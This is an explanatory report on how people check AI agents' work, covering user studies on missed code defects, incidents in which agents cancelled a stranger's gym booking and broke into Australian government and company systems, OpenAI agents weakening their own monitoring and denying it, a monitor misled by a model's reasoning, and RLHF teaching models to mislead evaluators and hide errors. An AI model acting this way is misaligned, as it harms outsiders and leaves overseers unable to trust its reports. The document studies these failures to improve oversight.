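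A component list, or software bill of materials, names the other software inside a product. It is most useful after someone discovers a compromise. Once Freund published his warning, an organisation with good lists could quickly find which of its systems contained XZ. Before the warning, the same lists would have shown XZ as an ordinary component. The malicious LiteLLM package came with an accurate list of its own files, including the harmful one.

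In a supplier attestation, a software company declares that it follows certain security practices. A presidential order of May 2021, issued a few months after the SolarWinds compromise was discovered, led the US government to require attestations from companies that sold it software. Federal agencies had to collect a standard form from each producer before using its software.

The White House budget office withdrew the requirement on 23 January 2026. Its stated reasons, quoted in Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026), included that the old process was "unproven and burdensome" and put compliance ahead of real investment in security. The new memorandum lets each agency decide what assurance it needs. Agencies may still use the form and ask for component lists, but neither is required, according to Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software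 Attestation Requirements* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) adds that the administration had already dropped a plan to write attestation into the Federal Acquisition Regulation.

SAFECode, an industry group, did not share the budget office's complaint. Lipner, who directs it, writes in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that the group did not find the form especially burdensome. Its main concern was that the form covered only some of the practices in the government's framework for secure development.

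The form was probably more useful for raising general standards than for finding a backdoor. Its questions were about how a company worked, and a company in SolarWinds' position could have answered them honestly without knowing that an intruder was in its systems. With the form, a named supplier did at least have to answer the same questions for every agency. An agency that buys software written by AI agents now has to decide for itself whether to ask how the supplier checks that code.

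## Programmers and office workers checking an AI agent's work

A lot of AI-written code gets only the checks that the person who asked for it chooses to do. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) collected accounts from scientists who write programs for their research. In 53% of the accounts, the scientist ran the generated code to see whether it worked. Only 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% mentioned a review by another person.

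Researchers can measure how often such checks fail by giving people work that contains a known error and counting how many notice.

### An agent that sometimes delivered faulty code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave six short programming tasks to each of 36 people with at least basic Python skills. For each task, participants read the requirements and asked a coding agent to write one function. They could then read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent. They handed the work over once it had passed automated checks and they were satisfied with it. The researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

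The agent delivered correct code in two of the six tasks. In two others, its code failed the checks, and a comment explained what was wrong. In the remaining two, the code contained a silent defect, an error that the supplied checks do not reveal. Each silent defect broke one of the less obvious requirements or made the code fail in an unusual case, so participants could find it by reading the code closely or trying the right example.

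Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). The other 43 cases were in effect sign-offs on faulty work.

They were also confident about that work. In 34 of the 43 cases (79%), participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first three tasks, their confidence averaged 4.3 when they had fixed the defect and 4.1 when they had not, so an overseer would have learned very little by asking how sure they were. The researchers then showed participants how their first three solutions had done, but this did not make their confidence a significantly better guide in the next three.

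Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked would have been more useful, but only for comparing one person's answers with each other. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on a five-point scale for the defect they fixed. But participants who generally rated themselves highly did not check more than those who rated themselves low.

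More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, but these rates are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The guesthouse owner, who cannot program, would presumably do no better than the beginners if she had to judge her website's code.

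### Where the checking broke down

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone to fixing the defect and retesting the code. But participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they succeeded (62% compared with 43%), which is consistent with more reading and thinking. Neither eye movements nor heart measurements reliably distinguished success from failure.

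In one task, the agent was supposed to total each member's charges, subtracting refunds and leaving out cancelled charges, but its faulty version ignored refunds. Running the example in the instructions would not necessarily reveal the error, and neither would testing a cancelled charge, though that was a sensible test. To catch it, a participant had to think of entering something like a $50 charge and a $50 refund, and then notice that the total was $50 instead of zero.

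Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each of the 71 cases:

| How the check ended | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way, such as by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible problem, but not the actual one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
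| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the study required, but in 34 of the 43 failures they never produced any evidence of the defect. Those 34 failed at the first of the four steps to an objection, where a trace of the defect has to reach the recipient. With code, the trace may not appear until somebody runs the right test.

Some participants left the choice of test to the agent. One asked it to handle unusual cases, and another ran tests that the agent had written. The inspector in the Bar Ray case made a similar mistake by letting the supplier explain how to test the cooling units.

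An overseer would care more about recognising a defect than fixing it, because someone who recognises a defect but cannot fix it can still refuse to sign off. Adding the four cases where the defect was recognised but not fixed to the 28 where it was fixed gives a detection rate of about 45%.

Participants improved during the session, fixing 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks were better aimed and they interpreted the results better. Practice may explain part of this, but participants had also just learned which of their first three solutions had failed, and one reported suspecting "a trap in the questions" as a result. Outside a laboratory, recipients are rarely told whether their earlier approvals were right.

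### The effect of a visible failure

Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure may also make people check more carefully, but that a single success may be enough to undo the effect. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases (50%) when it came straight after a task with a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a correct task came in between.

This is weak evidence, as the researchers acknowledge, because only six people were in the group with a correct task in between. If extra care simply wore off, people should return to their usual success rate, which was about 39% before they had seen any visible failure. The 9.1% rate is too low for this explanation alone. The difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty, but chance could still account for much of it. The paper gives an overall success rate of 40% after a visible failure, almost the same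 as before one, although the two groups' combined counts give 37%.

Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 other AI users and found some support for the idea that an agent's success makes people careless. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." If that is common, recipients will check least carefully when an agent has a long record of good work. XZ users were in the same position after two years of useful contributions from Jia Tan.

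### Checking an agent that browses the web

Most office work does not come with automated checks. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses the web for a user and records its steps in text and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who already knew something about agents.

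In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once. The final result was wrong in one of nine completed attempts to add a pizza to an online shopping cart, five of ten attempts to list the appetisers containing tuna on a website, and ten of twelve attempts to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

The most common problem with the aquarium errand, seen in six attempts, was that the agent estimated the child's ticket price because it could not find it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right answer. Only two participants realised that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay different prices. The agent had prompted one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website but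 trusted it anyway.

Nothing suggests that the agent had an ulterior motive for any of this. But it made choices that affected the answer, much as the guesthouse owner's agent chose a payment company. Most participants did not notice these choices. Participants found the record of the agent's steps long and repetitive, and several looked mainly at the final answer.

The second study tested three shorter displays. Participants, eight of whom had also taken part in the first study, judged whether answers the agent had already produced were correct.

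| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Written summary linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The researchers used different questions for each display, which may explain part of the difference. But participants' comments suggest why the flowchart did badly. People who approved wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable. An agent can follow a reasonable process, such as looking up a price on the right website, and still read the wrong price. The fruit-fly scientists had the opposite problem, because their agent's result looked fine but its method was wrong.

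For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made a display that combined the list of requirements and assumptions with the full record and linked each item to its evidence. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the ordinary record and four with the new display. Half the answers were wrong.

When participants caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary record. The 41-second saving is useful, but with so few participants the true effect could be zero. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the ordinary record, a difference the researchers do not consider meaningful. But when participants missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary record.

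The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new display because participants wrongly rejected no right answers, compared with two when they used the ordinary record.

The new display also seems to have made confidence less informative. With the ordinary record, participants were less confident on average about the wrong answers they approved (3.6) than about the right ones (5.0), so an overseer could have used their doubts to decide which approvals to recheck. With the new display, the averages were 4.8 for wrong answers and 4.7 for right ones. Each average comes from only 11 to 24 judgements, but the result is a reason not to assume that a clearer interface makes approvals more reliable.

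One possible reason is that the new display put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent claimed to have met. The researchers prepared the displays by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met also got a tick. A summary made this way from a dishonest agent's record would repeat the agent's false claims in a more convincing form.

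### How much an approval is worth for ordinary errors

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested another way to make checking easier. An assertion is a line of code stating something that must be true of a program's result, such as that a list contains no duplicates. Some researchers have proposed that programmers review AI-written assertions instead of reading all the code. The 86 programmers in the experiment judged 74% of correct assertions accurately but only 49% of incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Explanations in plain English did not improve accuracy overall, and poor explanations made participants more confident than no explanation did.

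The next table applies the earlier formula to ordinary errors, so the two rates are now how often reviewers object to faulty work and how often they object to correct work. The last column assumes that half the work is faulty before review.

| Experiment | Detection rate | False objection rate | Probability of an error after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues, silent defects | 45% | Not reported | Unknown |
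| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, ordinary record | 54% | 8% | 33% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, new display | 54% | 0% | 31% |
| Kaufman and colleagues, assertions | 49% | 26% | 41% |

These approvals are some evidence that the work is correct, whereas in the Indonesian road study, one resident's report of no corruption would have lowered a 50% probability of theft only to 49%. But participants in all three experiments still missed about half the errors, even though they had agreed to check the work and, in two of the experiments, their only task was to decide whether it was correct.

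### From errors to hidden aims

People would probably do worse at finding a hidden side objective than at finding these errors. A participant who read the instructions carefully could work out that a charge and an equal refund should cancel out. But they could not work out from the instructions that an agent had chosen a payment company for its own ends, because that choice breaks no requirement.

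In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed the refund defect in 9 of 12 cases. In another task, the agent merged back-to-back classes that should have stayed separate, and participants fixed that in only 1 of 12. The 39% average therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. An agent with a hidden aim has reason to favour the kind of defect that people overlook, and a model trained to win approval might learn to do so without any plan to deceive.

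Financial auditors also distinguish error from fraud. *Fraud Risk in the Financial Statement Audit*, a guide to a revised auditing standard from the accounting firm Crowe, explains that auditors are more likely to miss a serious misstatement caused by fraud than one caused by error, because people may have concealed the fraud or worked together. Auditors are trained specialists with access to a company's books, so concealment is unlikely to be less of a problem for ordinary recipients.

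An early experiment tested something closer to a hidden aim. In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023) found that professional developers accepted most of the insecure code suggested by an assistant that the researchers had tampered with.

Later studies have looked at what helps. Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior*, gave freelance developers a manipulated assistant that suggested an insecure way to store passwords. Warnings made developers more aware of security, but 32% of those warned about insecure suggestions still accepted them, often believing the suggestions were secure. Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, used ordinary AI assistants and found that explicitly asking freelancers to store passwords securely significantly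 improved their code.

Without such a request, many developers don't think about security at all. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), 14 professional developers used a coding agent on tasks with no stated security requirements. Most did not address security, even though the researchers had interviewed them about it just beforehand. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), participants knew that the researchers would evaluate the security of their code, but none wrote fully secure code, with or without an AI assistant. Most were confident that they had.

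Asking recipients to check something specific, such as how a program stores passwords, therefore seems to help more than general awareness. This is discouraging for detecting hidden aims, because an overseer cannot ask recipients to check for an aim that nobody has thought of.

### Longer use and higher stakes

Real recipients have some advantages over people in a laboratory. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study spent a few minutes on code they would never use, and one said they would check more on a serious task. The guesthouse owner will use her website every day, and if it doesn't handle refunds, a guest will soon complain.

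In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed professional developers in Bangladesh and found that 99.1% of 116 respondents had accepted AI-generated code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Those who read code more carefully tended to report fewer such cases. The survey could only cover bugs that somebody eventually discovered, and it did not measure what share of all bugs those were. The results still suggest that an overseer would learn more by asking recipients again after a few months than by relying on their first approval.

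Longer use does not help detect a hidden aim that never causes the recipient trouble. Higher stakes do not guarantee careful checking, because important work often has a deadline. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed admitted accepting lower-quality work when rushed.

The laboratory participants had advantages too. They had a full list of requirements and could all program. A third of their tasks contained a silent defect, so once they had seen their first results, they had good reason to be suspicious. Someone who has approved 50 good deliveries in a row has much less reason to spend ten minutes looking for a problem in the next one.

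### What happens to the objections

Records of real work show that people object to an agent's unrequested actions when they can see them. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to search 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents, and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or complained. In 38% of them, the agent had broken an explicit instruction, and in 23% it had misreported its own work, often by claiming success too early. In 10%, it had done more than the developer asked, for example by changing code when the developer had only wanted an explanation.

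The researchers counted only problems that developers noticed and mentioned in the conversation, so these figures do not give a detection rate. In 27% of the episodes, the conversation did not contain enough information to tell why the agent had gone wrong, even though the developer had pointed out the problem.

A hidden aim can look like an ordinary bug. A developer who discovers that a billing program ignores refunds will probably tell the agent to fix it and then approve the corrected version. If the agent had ignored refunds to benefit somebody, the correction would protect this customer, but the overseer would see only the approval. In an experiment, researchers know which errors they planted, so planted errors could also serve as a routine measurement. Outside an experiment, an overseer would need to see what recipients corrected before they approved the work, and compare those corrections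 across many customers to find out whether the same mistake that benefits somebody keeps recurring.

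## AI agents that satisfied the task and harmed outsiders

A billing program that ignores refunds will eventually cause trouble for the business that uses it. But when an agent harms an outsider, the recipient may lose nothing and may even gain. This happened on a very small scale to an Australian man who wanted a place in a gym class.

### The gym waiting list

The man, whom reporters call Andrew, used OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets an AI model act through websites, email and other services. His copy ran on Anthropic's Claude. According to TechSpot's *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026), the agent soon told him that a flaw in the gym's booking software let it reserve places weeks before they were normally available. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It cancelled the reservation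 of the person in first place, which moved Andrew up to third. It then told him about the cancellation, which it described as a test. Andrew asked it to put the person back, but it could not.

The cancellation was a side effect, not a hidden side objective. The agent removed a stranger from the list to do what Andrew wanted, and it did not hide this from him.

Andrew found out only because the agent told him in plain terms. Otherwise he would have seen only that he had moved from fourth to third, which happens whenever someone drops out. He minded, even though he had gained a place. According to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, he later had the agent email the software provider about the flaw. He also told his story to the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, which published it on 10 August 2026.

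So the case passed all four steps to an objection, but this did not help the person who lost the place. No published account mentions anyone telling that person what had happened. It is also unclear who would owe them anything. The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* quotes a technology lawyer who pointed out that software cannot be legally liable. That leaves Andrew, OpenClaw's developers, Anthropic and the gym as candidates, and there is little settled law on which of them would be liable.

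The story rests largely on Andrew's account and the messages he showed the ABC. Many readers doubted him because he works for a company that sells AI products. Nobody has said which Claude model he used. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that the latest models from the leading companies will usually refuse to do such things.

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the Australian government's cyber security agency, published a notice the day after the report. ASD (2026) recommends that people use agents only for low-risk tasks, and that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly those that may involve other users. Limiting agents to low-risk tasks would probably not have helped here, because booking a gym class sounds low-risk. Requiring approval might have helped. Andrew objected once he knew about the cancellation, so he would presumably have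 refused if the agent had asked him first.

### Why a recipient might not object

A recipient who gains from harm to somebody else has a reason not to report it, because she may have to give up what she gained and people may blame her for what her agent did. She also has a reason not to ask how the agent got the result, because if she doesn't know, she can keep it without having to decide whether she should.

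The gym case is evidence against the strongest version of this argument, that people who gain never object. Andrew objected promptly and then gave up some of his privacy by talking to a reporter.

But the gym case was an easy test. The user had gained only one place on a waiting list and was still third. The agent volunteered the information, so he never had to decide whether to look for it. He also worked in the industry and had been trying out OpenClaw, so a strange result may have interested him more than a place in the class did. If an agent instead won a small building firm a $200,000 contract by cancelling a rival's appointment with the client, the firm's owner would risk losing the contract by reporting it, and she might have to lay people off. Some owners would still report it, but an overseer should not expect the same response as in the gym case.

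Andrew's first gain also disadvantaged other people, because members who followed the rules could not book the places his agent reserved outside the normal booking window. OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, classifies this loss of fair access as a possible harm to other users. TechSpot's account mentions no objection from Andrew between learning of the early bookings and asking about the waiting list, though he may have had doubts that no reporter recorded. People would probably feel worse about removing one person from the top of a list than about taking places from people who had not yet tried to book. If so, recipients will be least likely to object when an agent does a little harm to each of many strangers.

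One case cannot show how often people in Andrew's position speak up. If he had thanked the agent and gone to the class, the case would not have been reported.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into an Australian government website. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and it had no customer who could object. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the incident using emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

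Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, where it retrieved public and non-public data and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said the data consisted of aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records (ABC News, *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says*, 2026).

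OpenAI also said that its models had been looking up answers to questions about Australia for an internal evaluation. Nobody outside the company seems to have ordered the research or received the results, so the closest thing to a sign-off would have been the evaluation's scoring. If the scoring checked only whether answers were correct, a figure from behind a security barrier would have earned the same mark as one from a public page. A paying customer would have had much the same difficulty telling them apart, because a correct figure for medical spending looks the same wherever it came from.

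OpenAI found the breach itself, in a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs, and its security team had documented it by 12 August. The company told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, 29 days later, on 10 September, which was 83 days after the breach. OpenAI said it had spent the time establishing the facts. It sent the notice at 2.42 am to an email address meant for tips from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed it until the following afternoon. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

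Services Australia has a round-the-clock security centre, but nothing in the released timeline suggests that it had noticed the breach before the email arrived. Its staff took until 15 September to confirm the weakness, even with OpenAI's description of it. The last of the four steps also went badly, because the report went to an inbox that staff checked once a day. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for the unauthorised access and concedes that it should have responded better.

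### Anthropic's test incidents

Anthropic found similar incidents when it searched its own records in July 2026. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models being tested for hacking ability got into the real systems of three organisations. In each test, the model had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional company's network. The model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected.

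The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic identified all three on 24 July and tried to contact the affected organisations three days later. It had reached two of them by the time it published its report, and neither had noticed anything. In one of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model then got into more of that company's systems. PyPI's automatic defences removed the package after about an hour, but removing a malicious package does not identify the systems it has already harmed.

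Anthropic at first missed a fourth incident because its search had not covered all the relevant transcripts. It later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment of the models' behaviour and concluded that they had been reckless, meaning that they kept trying to complete the task even when this could do harm. They had also explained away evidence that the systems were real. One model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. Another stopped its attack when it realised the target was real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran it from earlier points.

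Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything and no sign of any goal beyond the assigned task. If that is right, these were severe side effects without a hidden side objective. The distinction made little difference to the organisations whose systems the models entered, but it matters to an overseer, because a reckless agent that leaves an honest record is much easier to catch than one that hides its actions. However, Anthropic was assessing its own products, and had arranged for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate the incidents as well.

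Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. The finding about concealment does not cover this test. Both sets of tests asked models to carry out cyberattacks with the normal safeguards switched off, so the rate of 9 in 43 does not show how often an agent would harm outsiders while building a website.

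### Relying on the agent's own account

In its July report, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's values, partly because Claude had repeatedly written that it thought it was in a simulation. By September, Anthropic had decided that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from Claude's statements. Its researchers had replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. It was also more likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer.

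The model's explanations also misled a new automatic monitor that Anthropic tested, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitor caught the other incidents but would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it concluded from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed.

*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, an October 2026 ABC News article, reports OpenAI's account of two cases in which the company's agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

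The company must have had other evidence to know the denial was false, but Andrew had none. If he had asked how he got to third place and the agent had replied that somebody dropped out, he would have had no reason to doubt that answer.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Among jobs in which an agent harms an outsider, let r be the share in which it tells the recipient. Let m be the share of recipients who object once they have been told, and u the share who discover the harm and object without being told. The detection rate for harm to outsiders is then

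r × m + (1 − r) × u

Suppose r is 80%, m is 50% and u is 2%, all invented numbers. Recipients then object to about 40% of the harmful jobs. If r falls to 10% and the recipients are just as conscientious, they object to only about 7%.

The first figure mostly reflects how candid the agent was, so an overseer who measured it might wrongly conclude that recipients were good at noticing harm to others. Training models to report their own aims could raise r, if it worked. But an agent that harms outsiders in pursuit of a hidden aim has the most reason to keep quiet, so r is likely to be lowest in the cases an overseer most wants to find.

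### Complaints from the people harmed

An overseer could ask outsiders instead of the recipient, because outsiders don't share the recipient's reason to stay silent. When a development bank lends a government money for a dam or a road, the government is the recipient, and it may be delighted with the result while people nearby lose their homes. In 1993, the World Bank created the Inspection Panel to hear complaints from people harmed by such projects.

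Two or more people who think a Bank project has harmed them, or is likely to, can ask the panel to investigate. They must already have raised the problem with the Bank's staff and must connect the harm to the Bank's failure to follow its own policies, such as its rules on resettlement. The panel has three members, who are independent of the Bank's management and report to its board. Management has 21 working days to respond to a complaint. The panel then checks whether the complaint is eligible and recommends to the board whether to investigate. If the board approves an investigation, the complainants and the borrowing government can first try to settle the matter through mediation, which the Bank added as an option in 2020. Otherwise the panel examines the Bank's records, visits the area and reports what it finds. Management proposes a response, and the board decides whether to accept it.

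In one case, the Bank was paying to upgrade a road in western Uganda. In 2014 and 2015, people living along the road complained that construction workers had sexually abused local girls, some of whom had become pregnant. An engineer inspecting the finished road could not have detected such abuse. The Bank cancelled its funding in December 2015. The following year, the panel reported that the Bank had seriously failed to assess and supervise the risks of bringing a large workforce into the area. The Bank then set up a task force on gender-based violence and tightened its rules for later projects.

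The panel investigates the Bank's conduct, not that of the government or the contractor, and it cannot stop a project or order compensation. People can use it only if they know the Bank is involved, and some may fear retaliation from their own government. It is also a slow procedure for large harms. The panel received fewer than 200 complaints in its first 30 years.

An equivalent for AI agents would first have to help people find out that an agent had affected them. The Ugandan villagers knew what had happened and who was building the road, but the person at the top of the gym's waiting list would have found the reservation gone and probably blamed the gym or the app. The booking company could look up which account had cancelled it, but would still need a way to tell that an agent had used the account and which company's model it ran on. Agents could identify themselves to the websites they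 use, although an agent trying to avoid complaints might not.

Developers would also have to notify people when they discover harm themselves. In the Medicare case and the three incidents that Anthropic reported in July, the developer found in its own records what the victims had missed. Anthropic began contacting the affected organisations three days after it identified the incidents, while OpenAI took at least 29 days. A fixed deadline and a monitored contact point would have made a large difference in Australia.

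Investigators would need access to the agent's records without relying on its explanation or the user's goodwill. Getting this access is harder with AI agents than with a development bank, because the records may contain a user's private messages, and some may exist only on the computer of the person who benefited. However, investigators who receive a complaint at least know where to look. Anthropic had to search hundreds of millions of transcripts because nobody had complained.

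Investigators would also need a standard for judging the agent. The panel uses the Bank's own policies, and an AI equivalent could use the rules a developer publishes for its models. A rule against cancelling other people's reservations is easy to apply, but many cases would be less clear. For example, an agent that books the last table at a restaurant for its user also leaves someone else without one.

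The number of small harms may be the hardest part to manage. Few people would file a complaint over a waiting list, and no three-member panel could investigate every lost place. The booking company is better placed to collect such complaints because it can see if hundreds of customers are losing reservations in the same way. It could report the pattern to the developer, who could check whether the same model was responsible. That check would not show why the model was doing it, and outsiders who never notice the harm would not complain.

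## Training AI systems on human approval

A booking company can collect complaints about an AI agent to find out how the agent behaves. A developer can also use people's reactions to change that behavior, by training the agent to produce more of the work people approve and less of the work they reject. Approval is then a reward as well as a measurement, and training strengthens whatever behavior leads people to approve.

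Much of what earns approval is good work. The guesthouse owner is more likely to approve a site that takes bookings than one that crashes. But she will approve a site that exposes her guests' phone numbers just as readily as one that keeps them private, because she cannot see the difference. If the agent fails to connect her calendar, she may prefer a version that hides the error message to one that shows it, and training on her approval would then teach the agent to hide errors.

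### How RLHF works

The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs or say which of two they prefer. Asking a person about every output would cost too much, so the developer uses these judgements to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict what people will like. The original model then produces many more outputs, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the original model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

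Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three quantities in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. True quality is whether the work is correct, which experts with unlimited time could establish. Human judgement is one person's assessment of the work after a few minutes. The learned reward is an automated estimate of that judgement. A billing program that ignores refunds has low true quality, but a hurried reviewer may approve it, and a reward model trained on such reviews will score it highly.

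Training directly raises only the learned reward, which imitates human judgments. Sometimes a model exploits an error in the reward that people would not make. For example, researchers once trained a model to score well on an automatic measure of summaries, and it produced barely readable text. Anyone who looked at the summaries could see the problem. The problem is harder to notice when the reward misses the same faults that people miss, because they will then approve the faulty work too.

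### More approval without more correct answers

Wen and colleagues tested this with two small language models. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve difficult problems. The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups judged work from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct judgements.

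Two of the three training runs used the reading task. One of these used a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and the other used a reward model trained on the general preferences of chatbot users. The third run rewarded programs based on two simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
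|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase is not due to a different set of questions.

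In the first row, the detection rate for wrong answers fell from 59% to about 35%. Suppose that half of all answers are wrong and that evaluators also object to 20% of correct answers (an invented figure). An approval would then have lowered the probability of an error from 50% to 34% before training, but only to 45% afterwards. A developer who watched the approval rate would have thought the model was improving, while each approval became weaker evidence that an answer was correct.

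Evaluators made more mistakes after RLHF even though they put in at least as much effort. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. The effect was widespread, with between 71% and 90% of evaluators making more mistakes, depending on the training run. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the model gave more correct answers, and its wrong ones misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than training in general.

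### How wrong programs passed the evaluators' tests

Before designing the reward for programs, Wen and colleagues watched people check code. The people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. Wen and colleagues therefore rewarded any program that passed the two simplest of about 34 existing tests for its problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's judgements, close to the correlation of 0.63 between one person's judgements and another's.

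A program that should sort any list of numbers might fail when a number appears twice. An evaluator who tries 3, 1, 2 would see it work. Training on tests like that strongly rewards the model for sorting short, ordinary lists correctly, but not for handling repeated numbers. The evaluators later wrote their own tests, which the model had never seen but which resembled the ones it had been rewarded for passing. Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed an evaluator's first test, but after training they could pass all three to five.

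The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions. They contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first. Evaluators therefore relied more on running tests, which the programs had become good at passing. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

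The programming result partly reflects the study's design, because the researchers chose a reward that imitated a known weakness in human checking. The reading results are better evidence about ordinary RLHF, since both reward models learned from real human judgements. The models were also small by current standards. A more capable model would get more answers right but might make its remaining errors harder to find. The silent defects that participants missed in a newer coding agent's work had also passed the supplied checks, but researchers had planted those defects.

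### Why hiding an error can earn more than admitting it

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain mathematically what happens when evaluators see only part of an agent's work. In their main example, an agent installs software on a user's computer and the evaluator sees only a log. The agent can run a command in a way that keeps error messages out of the log.

The table below is a simplified version with invented values. A hidden failure is worse than a visible one because the user will run into it later without knowing the cause.

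| Outcome | What the log shows | True value | Evaluator's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation succeeds | Success | 10 | 10 |
| Installation fails, error visible | Error | −2 | −2 |
| Installation fails, error hidden | Nothing | −5 | −0.5 |

When the log shows nothing, the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure, worth −5, and a 90% chance that it never tried to install the program, worth 0. The evaluator's estimate is therefore −0.5, which is higher than the −2 for an honest error message.

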